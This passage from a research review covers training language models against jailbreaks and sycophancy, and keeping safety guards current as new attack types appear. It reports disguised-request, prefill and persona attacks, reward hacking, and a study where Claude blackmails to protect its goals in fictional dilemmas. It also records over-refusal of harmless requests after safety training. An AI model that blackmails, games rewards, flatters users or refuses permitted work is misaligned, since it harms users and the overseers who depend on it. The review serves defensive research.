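| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
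| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |

BCT nearly eliminated Gemini's compliance on ClearHarm, but Gemini then refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. These extra refusals resemble over-stability. If someone changes a harmful request into a similar-looking harmless one, the model should help, and a model that still refuses has not responded to the change. The training did not require the model to distinguish such requests, because every target answer was a refusal.

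It is uncertain how much the training increases refusals of harmless requests. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful, so the refusal rates would be much lower in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in to prevent such refusals, and they expect adding them would help. In some of their other BCT runs, Gemini refused fewer harmless requests but was less protected.

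Models trained with ACT usually refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with BCT but blocked far fewer attacks. The two methods also change the network differently. In a Gemma 3 4B model trained against sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between the activations that ACT is designed to bring together, and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Using both on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

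### Training on the answers the model currently gives

BCT saves its target answers before training starts, so the model never sees corrections to the mistakes it makes along the way. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, sample answers from the model as it trains. At each step, the model answers the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores every token of that answer. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model's current behaviour. The loss is the KL divergence in the opposite direction:

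> KL( p_θ(· | altered) ‖ p₀(· | clean) )

Suppose the frozen copy refuses the plain request with probability 0.99, and the model in training refuses the disguised one with probability 0.5. BCT's divergence is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. The on-policy divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. It is larger because it heavily penalises answers that the frozen copy would almost never give. Both divergences are zero when the two models behave identically, so the methods differ in how the model changes during training and in how it behaves if training ends before the two match.

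On-policy training reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, averaged over three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, while the ordinary output-level method reduced them to 11.2%. Accuracy on questions without a user's opinion hardly changed. On a fixed set of disguised requests, both methods cut compliance from 32–38% to 4% or less. On-policy training also almost fully resisted an attacker trained against each defended model. Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for the ordinary method under that attack, so the size of on-policy training's advantage is unclear.

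Ordinary and on-policy training differed most in how much they reduced models' other capabilities. Ordinary training against sycophancy lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while on-policy training kept it within about seven points of its original scores. Ordinary training against jailbreaks reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy on all three tests. Irpan and colleagues did not see such losses in their models, so part of the on-policy advantage may arise because ordinary training suited gpt-oss-20b badly. On-policy training also needs more computation, because the model has to write new answers at every step.

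Han and colleagues also used the same loss to change a model's behaviour. The frozen copy's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, but the prompt for the model in training did not. The model had to learn to give the warning without the reminder. On safety topics absent from training, the on-policy method beat ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and matched it in the third. Consistency training can therefore teach a model to respond to something it previously overlooked, if some version of the prompt already produces the right answer.

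Adversarial training can also act on internal activations. In latent adversarial training, an inner step searches for the shift in activations that does the most damage, and an outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues with δ added inside the network instead of to the input. ACT compares activations from two real prompts and needs no search, but it covers only the alterations in its training data. A search over activations can find weaknesses that none of those prompts expose, though it may also find states that no prompt could produce. Irpan and colleagues describe this difference but do not test which method protects better.

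### Training against one failure and testing on others

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran cross-tests between three failures on Gemma-3-27B. The failures were sycophancy, vulnerability to prefill attacks (which act on the model's reply instead of the prompt), and replies that resemble distress after a user rejects the model's answers up to twenty times in a row. An AI judge scored the distress-like replies from 0 to 10. The researchers used MLPCT, a relative of ACT that compares a different set of activations, for sycophancy and BCT for the other two failures.

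| Trained against | Sycophancy (ratio to untrained model) | Harmful requests (ClearHarm) | Distress score | Prefill attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Disguised requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Distress (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues contradict themselves about what the figures 0.49 and 0.87 measure. Alongside these cross-tests, they present them as rates of compliance with harmful requests, which would mean that training against distress made the model much more dangerous. In an appendix, they present them as rates of refusal, which would mean that the training made it much safer.

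The appendix is more likely to be right. It treats the rise as a gain and attributes about 40% of it to fine-tuning in general, because a control model trained on ordinary instructions refused 65% of the requests. The introduction also says that activation-level training against distress reduced refusals, which matches those methods' scores of 0.34 to 0.39 in the appendix.

The table's 0.52 for prefill attacks on the untrained model may also be wrong. It matches the paper's figure for Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper gives 0.36 for Gemma. If 0.36 is the right baseline, the apparent improvements in the last column nearly disappear. The paper's per-model results also give sycophancy rates of 0.267 before MLPCT and 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15 instead of 0.04.

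Gautam and colleagues explain the cross-tests by arguing that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. They cite the 0.87 result as an example of backfiring. They reason that a model that has learned to stay calm and keep engaging with a difficult user would also engage with a dangerous request. But if 0.87 is a refusal rate, this backfiring did not happen.

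The explanation is hard to support even if 0.87 is a compliance rate. Training on disguised requests teaches a model to refuse, which should conflict with staying engaged under rejection, yet it reduced the distress score from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as far as direct training did. The same training reduced sycophancy by more than half, but compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, to 0.51. The model is very unlikely to have transferred a correction to other failures when it had not learned that correction for the failure it was trained on. Irpan and colleagues got far better results with BCT on a similar Gemma model, after trying several learning rates and updating more of the network's parameters.

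Other tests of the model trained against distress give better evidence of backfiring. Misleading arguments swayed it more easily, and its rate of biased answers rose by 14.4 points on that part of a bias test. Gautam and colleagues also tried persona attacks, which lead a model to take on a harmful character, in two formats that carry the same information. The model's average safety score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 in one format but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 in the other, with drops for all five characters tested. The score of a control model trained on ordinary instructions also fell in the second format, but only to 67.8.

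These results fit the idea that the model had become more accommodating in general. They also show that transfer can reverse when the format of an attack changes, so the type of failure alone is not enough to predict transfer. To test the explanation fairly, someone would have to judge which pairs of failures need the same correction before seeing the scores.

BCT trained directly against persona attacks was too broad in another way. After training on one harmful character, a 27-billion-parameter model no longer took on any of the 44 characters tested. Twenty of these were harmless, such as Marie Curie, and before training the model had adopted their identities 97% of the time on average. The defence is very reliable, but it may be over-stable for someone who wants the model to play Curie in a history lesson.

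The activation-level methods made distress worse, raising the score to between 5.31 and 6.11. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the methods' need to compare a clean prompt with an altered one. The clean prompt contains only the original question, while the altered one adds a rejected answer and the user's reaction, so most of the positions being compared have no clean counterpart. In prefill attacks, the attack comes after the prompt, so the network's activations over the prompt are the same with or without it, and these methods have almost nothing to train on. BCT trains on the reply itself and brought both failures close to zero.

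### When the clean answer already contains the fault

Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the answer to the clean prompt was safe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied models that were already faulty before consistency training. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. The table shows the results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination. A negative change means the fault became less frequent.

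| Induced fault | ACT, runs that improved | ACT, average change | BCT, runs that improved | BCT, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow harmful training) | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a planted artefact | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
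| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy increased in this study, although it had fallen in the one by Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already systematically sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts often showed this fault, and training copied it to the altered prompts. The increase was clear for ACT but not statistically significant for BCT. Averaged across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in instruction-tuned versions, so the risk may be smaller for finished chat models.

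The planted artefact most closely resembles those in NLI data. In the training reviews, a word such as "ambiance" appeared with middling restaurant ratings, and the test reversed this pattern. Neither ACT nor BCT had a significant effect. The other five methods train the model on answers it produces or selects itself, and about half of their 173 runs improved. This is unsurprising, because these methods leave the artefact in the review when the model answers. If the artefact influences all the answers, agreement between them doesn't show that the model ignored it.

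Africa and Mani also worked out when selecting among a model's own answers should make a fault more common. If the method keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, the fault becomes more common when faulty answers tend to score higher than sound ones, and less common when they tend to score lower. Suppose 30% of answers are faulty and the method picks one of three. If faulty answers always score highest, the method picks a faulty answer unless all three are sound, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they always score lowest, it picks a faulty answer only when all three are faulty, so the rate falls to 0.3³, or about 3%.

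In practice, scores had little relation to faults, and methods that generated a single answer often worked as well as those that chose among several. As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on one answer it had generated per prompt, with no selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training a model on its own output, but ACT and BCT achieved a much larger reduction of about 50 points.

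They suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, they report that a small and a large model's answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this measures how two models differ, whereas the explanation concerns how one model's behaviour varies between prompts.

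### Consistency as a general aim

Despite such risks, Pres and colleagues favour training for consistency in general. They trace sycophancy, contradictory factual claims and false confidence to the practice of judging each answer separately. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable by itself, and the fault becomes visible only when it is compared with the answer that the same model gives to a user with the opposite opinion. They therefore define a function φ over a group of prompts and answers, which is 0 when the answers stand in the right relation to each other and −1 otherwise.

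When constraint-based posterior regularisation enforces φ, the permitted set Q contains every distribution q over groups of answers under which φ averages at least zero. Since φ is never positive, q must assign zero probability to inconsistent groups. This is stricter than the verb rule of Ganchev and colleagues, which only had to hold on average. The nearest permitted distribution is the model's own, restricted to consistent groups and rescaled.

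Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.3 on the altered one. If it answers the two prompts independently, it outputs A both times with probability 0.27 and B both times with probability 0.07. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.79 and 0.21, so A is still the more likely answer. But if the probabilities of A were 0.6 and 0.2, the model would output A both times with probability 0.12 and B both times with probability 0.32, and A's rescaled probability would be only 0.27. Enforcing agreement would then make the model usually wrong on the clean prompt, where it had been right with probability 0.6.

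BCT avoids this by holding the clean answer fixed, which would leave A at 0.6 on both prompts. But it also copies the clean answer when that answer is wrong, as with Africa and Mani's sycophantic models. Either way, something outside the consistency objective has to make the answers correct.

Pres and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training, partly because a model could otherwise become consistent by being uselessly cautious. They also accept that consistency may make models too rigid where context should matter, and they do not aim for perfect consistency. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a good one, in reply to the possible objection that specifying the right relations is as hard as specifying the right answers. Their argument is plausible when the same question is asked with and without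 a user's opinion, but less convincing for NLI, where someone must already understand the sentence to know whether a changed word should change the label.

### Demonstrations and reasons

Consistency training shows a model what to do without explaining why some changes to a prompt matter and others don't. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that explanations can help training carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can protect itself or its goals by unethical means such as blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it behaved badly, averaged over three tests.

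| Training data | Amount of text | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

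Every example in the first dataset of similar dilemmas showed an assistant declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples removed only about a third of the bad behaviour. To get answers that gave reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the training answers, then deleted those instructions before training. This has the same structure as consistency training, with the instructed prompt serving as the clean prompt. It also resembles the safety-fact experiments of Han and colleagues, where the better prompt adds material to the ordinary one.

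Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a test less able to detect a problem that remains elsewhere. Training on the advice data led to better audit results, although that data is much less like the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it.

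In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the subject of the data was not enough by itself and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Because the datasets differed in both subject and preparation, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of giving reasons. The experiments also used only Anthropic's models and tests, and mostly its small and medium-sized models.

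Researchers at Anthropic proposed a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains the model on documents that explain the intended principles before training it on demonstrations. They suspect that demonstrations often fail to generalise because they do not determine which rule the model should learn. The same ambiguity produces dataset artefacts, as in the toy dataset of Belinkov and colleagues, where the intended rule and the shortcut fit the training examples equally well.

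## Updating a model when a new type of attack appears

Developers have to choose a defence before they know every attack it will face. A classifier trained against synonym swaps may meet deliberate misspellings after its release, and a chat model that resists one way of disguising harmful requests may meet another. The developer can then update the system, and four measurements show how well the update worked:

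- Success on the new type: how often the system now gives the right answer under the new attack.
- Retention: how well it still resists the attack types it could already handle.
- Ordinary accuracy: how well it does on inputs that nobody has attacked. For a filter that blocks harmful requests, this includes how many harmless ones it lets through.
- Cost: how many examples, hours of computing and hours of human work the update takes.

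A system can do well on some of these criteria by failing others. For example, a filter that blocks every input resists all attacks, old and new, but is unusable because it also blocks legitimate inputs.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, made part of this precise for image classifiers. Let K(t) be the set of attack types that the developer knows at time t, and let P(x, y, h) be the changed input that attack P produces from an input x with label y against a model h. They measure the loss under the worst known attack:

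> L(h, t) = the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over P in K(t) of loss( h(P(x, y, h)), y ) ]

Their definition sets a grace period and two limits on this loss. During the grace period after a new attack appears, the loss may rise to the higher limit. Afterwards it must be back below the lower one. Suppose the limits are error rates of 40% and 70%, and the grace period is two days. A model whose error rate jumps from 35% to 65% and falls to 38% within a day meets the definition, but one whose error rate jumps to 90% fails it, even if an update brings the rate back below 40% within an hour. So the definition also requires some resistance to attacks that nobody has seen yet.

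### Training on a few examples of the new attack

The update that takes the least work is to continue training the model on a handful of examples of the new attack. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this method to find out why models fail on challenge sets. They took a model trained on the original data and trained it further on a small part of the challenge set, stopping when its accuracy on the original development data had not improved for five passes. They then tested it on both the original data and the challenge set.

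| Challenge score after the update | Original score after the update | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Unchanged | The original data lacked variety, and the model could learn what was missing |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model itself has a weakness that some exposure does not fix |
| Rises or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because one has an artefact that the other lacks |

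All three patterns occurred. Two NLI challenge sets add a meaningless phrase to MNLI hypotheses, either "and true is true" (to change word overlap) or "and false is not true" (to add a negation). After training on 100 examples from either set, ESIM, a network from before BERT, closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. Further training hardly helped on misspelled words, even when ESIM could read individual letters, so its weakness was not only in how it represented words.

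The first result is limited evidence about artefacts because the added phrase is the same every time, so a network only has to learn to ignore four or five words. It could do that and still rely on word overlap in ordinary sentences, such as those in HANS.

On numerical reasoning, ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the gap, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that 35% of the challenge examples have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and that 95% of those are neutral. Three such simple rules correctly classify more than 80% of the set. The model probably learned a new artefact from the update, which then caused errors on the original data.

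Training the reading network BiDAF on 400 examples with distracting sentences closed more than 60% of the performance gap, but lowered its performance on normal questions by about 7%. BiDAF had lost only 0.7 points when Jia and Liang trained it on original and altered passages together. They also used far more examples, which may explain part of the difference, but keeping the original data probably prevented much of the loss.

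Updating can also make larger networks worse on ordinary inputs. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports further training RoBERTa-large, which already judged statements about tables, on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model improved on examples where the alteration reversed the right answer, but got worse on the original test sets. This attack exposes over-stability, where a model keeps its answer when it should change it, so the conflict between new and ordinary inputs is not limited to over-sensitivity.

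### A penalty that carries over between attacks

These experiments add one new type to a model with no earlier defence, so they can't measure retention. Dai and colleagues' work can, because they updated the same image classifier three times. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss, both before release and at each update:

> L(h, t) + λ · the average over examples of [ the maximum over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

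In this formula, h(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes before converting them to probabilities, C(x) is the set of changes the attack allows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same purpose as smoothness regularisation, but it compares scores instead of probabilities, so a network can't reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident.

The justification is a bound on how differently a model can perform under two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be its average losses under them, with L₁ the larger, and let M₁ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the scores change. On any one example, the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two attacked inputs' scores. That distance is at most the sum of their distances from the scores of the original input, since one can always travel by way of the original. Averaged over n examples,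 this gives

> L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ + max over C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ ] + D

The last term, D, allows for chance in the choice of examples. It equals M₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n ), where M₂ is the largest possible loss, n is the number of examples and ρ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.05, D is about 1.4% of M₂.

The bound has two weaknesses as a guarantee. It limits the gap between the two losses but not their size, so a network that gives every image the same scores satisfies it perfectly. It also depends on how far the second attack can move the scores, which the developer can't measure before that attack exists. Training reduces the term for the known attack, but the developer can only find out by experiment whether the other term shrinks with it.

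### How much the classifier forgot

Dai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 photographs to resist one kind of noise. They then added small spatial distortions, a second kind of noise and colour changes, one at a time, with a short update for each. The networks with the penalty were trained with it from the start. The table tracks accuracy against the spatial distortions, introduced in the first update. "Worst of four" counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

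| Attacks used in each update | Distortions, after update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | Worst of four, at the end | Ordinary accuracy, at the end | Hours for update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 54.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 61.5 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 90.5 | 4.2 |
| Mixture of all known | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 86.6 | 2.3 |
| Mixture of all known, with penalty | 65.1 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 87.6 | 3.4 |
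| Worst known for each image | 58.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 83.6 | 8.5 |

Training on only the newest attack almost completely destroyed the earlier defence. A developer who checked only ordinary photographs (90.4%) and the newest attack (69.0%) would have thought the final update had succeeded. The penalty slowed the forgetting, but continuing to train on the old attacks did more to prevent it.

Forgetting also depended on how similar the attacks were. When the network updated on only the newest attack learned spatial distortions, its accuracy against the original noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When it then learned the second kind of noise, its accuracy against the original kind recovered to 70.5% without any training on that kind.

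The penalty's advantage in training time depends on whether the developer has more time before or after release. Initial training took 17.2 hours with the penalty and 8.7 without it. Over the whole sequence, the mixture with the penalty took 26.9 hours and reached 34.9% on the worst of the four attacks, while updating on the worst known attack without the penalty took 26.8 hours and reached 36.0%. However, the last update took 3.4 hours with the first method and 8.5 with the second, and after release, users remain exposed until each update is finished. Training a new network on the worst of all four attacks took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4%.

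On two other image datasets, training from scratch beat updating, and Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which is better in general. They also tested random noise as a substitute that takes less computation. Penalising the effect of the noise improved resistance to unseen attacks when used during initial training, but often made the final network worse when used during updates.

Other work on images also finds severe forgetting. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a basic updating method failed to keep its defence against earlier attacks, and that forgetting is worse when strong attacks come before weak ones.

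### What is known about forgetting in text models

There is less evidence from text, and much of it concerns updates made for reasons other than new attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares ten pairs of models before and after ordinary fine-tuning, using six attack methods on four datasets. Robustness fell by 16.84% on average in the eight pairs that used the BERT architecture and rose in the two that used Electra. A developer can therefore weaken a defence with an update unrelated to attacks.

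*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns a series of language tasks, including news classification, summarisation and NLI. A smoothness term gave the model most of its resistance to small input shifts, while a separate term that links old and new tasks did the most to limit forgetting. This agrees with the image results, in which a penalty on sensitivity could not replace training on old attacks. However, this experiment introduces a sequence of new tasks rather than a sequence of new attacks.

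### Replacing a part in front of the model

A developer can also correct the model's input instead of changing the model. Jones and colleagues' robust encodings do this for typing errors. Their encoder sorts 100,000 common words into clusters, tending to group words that can be mistyped the same way, and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. It assigns a misspelled word to the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from. Most sentences then have only a few possible encodings however someone misspells them, so a program can check every encoding. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks.

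| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on added random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Typo corrector in front of BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encodings in front of BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The true difference is even larger, because the encodings were tested against every permitted typo and the other three systems against only a limited search. However, retraining on random typos is a weak form of retraining, and using the most damaging typos might have worked better.

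The encodings lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.1 points, and the loss was greatest on MNLI (15.5 points). This is plausible because one word often decides the label in MNLI. Merging words removes over-sensitivity but makes the model over-stable, so it can miss a change of word that changes the label.

Jones and colleagues built new clusters for a second attack, which reorders the letters inside words. The new system scored 81.4% in the worst case, while BERT alone fell to 15.7%. Developers who swap in a new encoder must also retrain the model behind it on the new codes. To defend against both attacks at once, the encoder would have to merge words that either attack could confuse, so the model could distinguish fewer words.

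Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe a text normaliser that needs no retraining. Its rules undo changes to characters before the text reaches the model, for example by turning decorative letters back into standard ones. To cover a new attack, an engineer writes and tests one more function. Bitton et al. tried the normaliser with five hate-speech classifiers, whose average scores were as follows:

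| Change to the text | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Added punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Added spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Typing errors (no rule) | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normaliser restores the full score when a rule exactly reverses the change, without lowering the score on ordinary text, but it does nothing when no rule applies. Bitton and colleagues asked security specialists to write 98 hateful texts that would evade the system, and gave them its code for the second half of the session. On these texts, the average score rose only from 39.5 to 41.3, largely because the specialists used many changes that the rules did not cover.

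Retraining had not prepared the classifiers for these changes either. They had been trained for one to four rounds on difficult examples written by people. The fourth-round model scored 81.1 on unaltered text, compared with 57.8 for the first-round model, but invisible characters lowered its score to 49.0. Bitton and colleagues recommend using rules to handle changes to characters and retraining to handle changes to meaning. This fits these results, since no simple function can undo a well-chosen synonym.

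### Rules that are already in place

A model needs no update if its existing rules already cover the new attack. With Zhou and colleagues' constraints, BERT coped much better with distracting sentences even after training only on synonym swaps, though the constraints suited that test unusually well. The normaliser's score on typing errors did not change because its rules did not cover that type of attack.

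A penalty that enforces a general property, such as that of Dai and colleagues, can help against more types of attack but is less certain to work. Before any update, their network trained against one kind of noise classified 2.1% of spatially distorted images correctly without the penalty and 48.2% with it, though the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. In a separate test with a weaker penalty, an attacker could choose the most damaging of twelve attack types for each image, and accuracy was 0.1% without the penalty and 5.9% with it. The penalty therefore gives an update a better starting point, but it would not protect a system on its own.

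### Learning from one observed attack

Chat models can use a separate, replaceable classifier that reads each request and blocks harmful ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose updating this classifier quickly each time someone discovers a new way past it. They see this as an alternative to seeking a permanent defence, since people had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release.

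Their benchmark tests six attack strategies on three chat models, all protected by the same 8-billion-parameter guard. The defender sees one or a few successful examples of each strategy. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy that keep the style but change the harmful aim, and the defender trains the guard on these and harmless requests.

After an update based on one example of each strategy, the guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. The average success rate over both test sets was about 1.3% when the update included the imitations, compared with 12% when it didn't.

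Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold. They lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained guard did, because they match the surface text of an attack, which is the easiest part for an attacker to change.

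The experiment favours the guard in three ways. The altered versions still use the six strategies it was trained on, so they don't test how it responds to a new one. The benchmark doesn't introduce the strategies one after another, so it can't show whether learning a new one weakens the defence against an old one. And the researchers measured refusals of harmless requests on WildChat, the same collection of chats that supplied harmless training examples, which they acknowledge probably helped. Everyday chats also rarely resemble harmful requests, so the test would miss refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, a problem that consistency training caused in Gemini.

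The approach also works only if someone notices the new attack and the harm done before the update is tolerable. Peng and colleagues note that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### Noticing that an attack is new

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the detection of new types of attack. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot. They started from a test in which a widely used 8-billion-parameter guard model blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests under three kinds of disguise.

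Their own guard is a much smaller network, with 137 million parameters. It compares its internal representation of each request with the averages for safe and unsafe training requests, and treats a request as new if it is far from both. It then updates itself on the new requests through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It recognised new requests with an F1 of 96.1%, and typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates of one example each.

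Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on ten attack types in turn, testing it on each type only after the update on that type. It blocked 100% of the attacks. The test can't support their conclusion that the guard retained what it had learned, because to measure forgetting they would have had to test the first type again after the tenth update.

Their scores on ordinary requests may also overstate how well the guard works. The test set has 640 unsafe and 314 safe requests, so if F1 counts "unsafe" as the positive class, a guard that called every request unsafe would score 80.3%. When Yang and colleagues updated every weight instead of using LoRA, the guard blocked all the attacks and scored 80.0% to 80.1% on ordinary requests, whichever attack it had learned. That is close to what it would score if it had learned to block nearly everything. With LoRA the median was 85.2%, so the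 guard they describe as retaining "over 85%" scored only about five points more than one that blocks everything.

### A guard updated in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been updating in live use since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. The rest of the process is mostly automatic:

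1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful topic, the harmless ones concern the same topic, so the guard can't succeed by blocking the topic altogether.
2. The current guard classifies all of them. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
3. The system trains a fresh copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones.
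4. The new guard goes into service if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it gets further training or new data.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The table gives F1 scores for the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, in order of appearance.

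| Threat | At first release | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
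| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard's score on each earlier threat fell by no more than about 1.5 points at any stage, and its scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that forgetting is avoidable, probably because every update retrains the guard on all the data. Retraining takes about six hours for a guard of this size, but a large chat model would need far more compute.

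Before any updates, the guard was too lenient on one new threat, gambling, and too strict on another, role-play. It caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones, so it was responding to the style of the requests much more than to their content. A single instruction to be stricter would have improved the results on gambling and worsened them on role-play. After the updates, the guard caught about 98% or more of the harmful requests in both cases and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

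Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the same threats. Its detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because they look like ordinary text, so the guard never learned them. The attacks in AdaptiveGuard's original tests all had unusual wording or formats, which are much easier to detect. Ming and colleagues built a rival system, but the explanation is convincing, since a detector of unusual inputs is likely to miss text in a familiar style.

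Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to human staff after two failed attempts. Ming and colleagues give scores for only six of the 15. They start timing when staff confirm a threat, so the 16 to 24 hours exclude the time it went unnoticed, and they do not say how many harmful requests got through in that time. They measure false alarms on prepared test sets, not on the live traffic where customers would experience them. Threats that nobody has noticed are missing from both the 15 and the tests.

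### Why the next attack remains a problem

Training on earlier attacks protects a model against a new one only to the extent that the new attack resembles them. In the Sangfor table, each update did little to improve the guard's scores on threats it had not yet been trained on. Its score on requests written in mathematical symbols rose by about 11 points over five rounds of updates, then by another 28 when it was updated on that threat.

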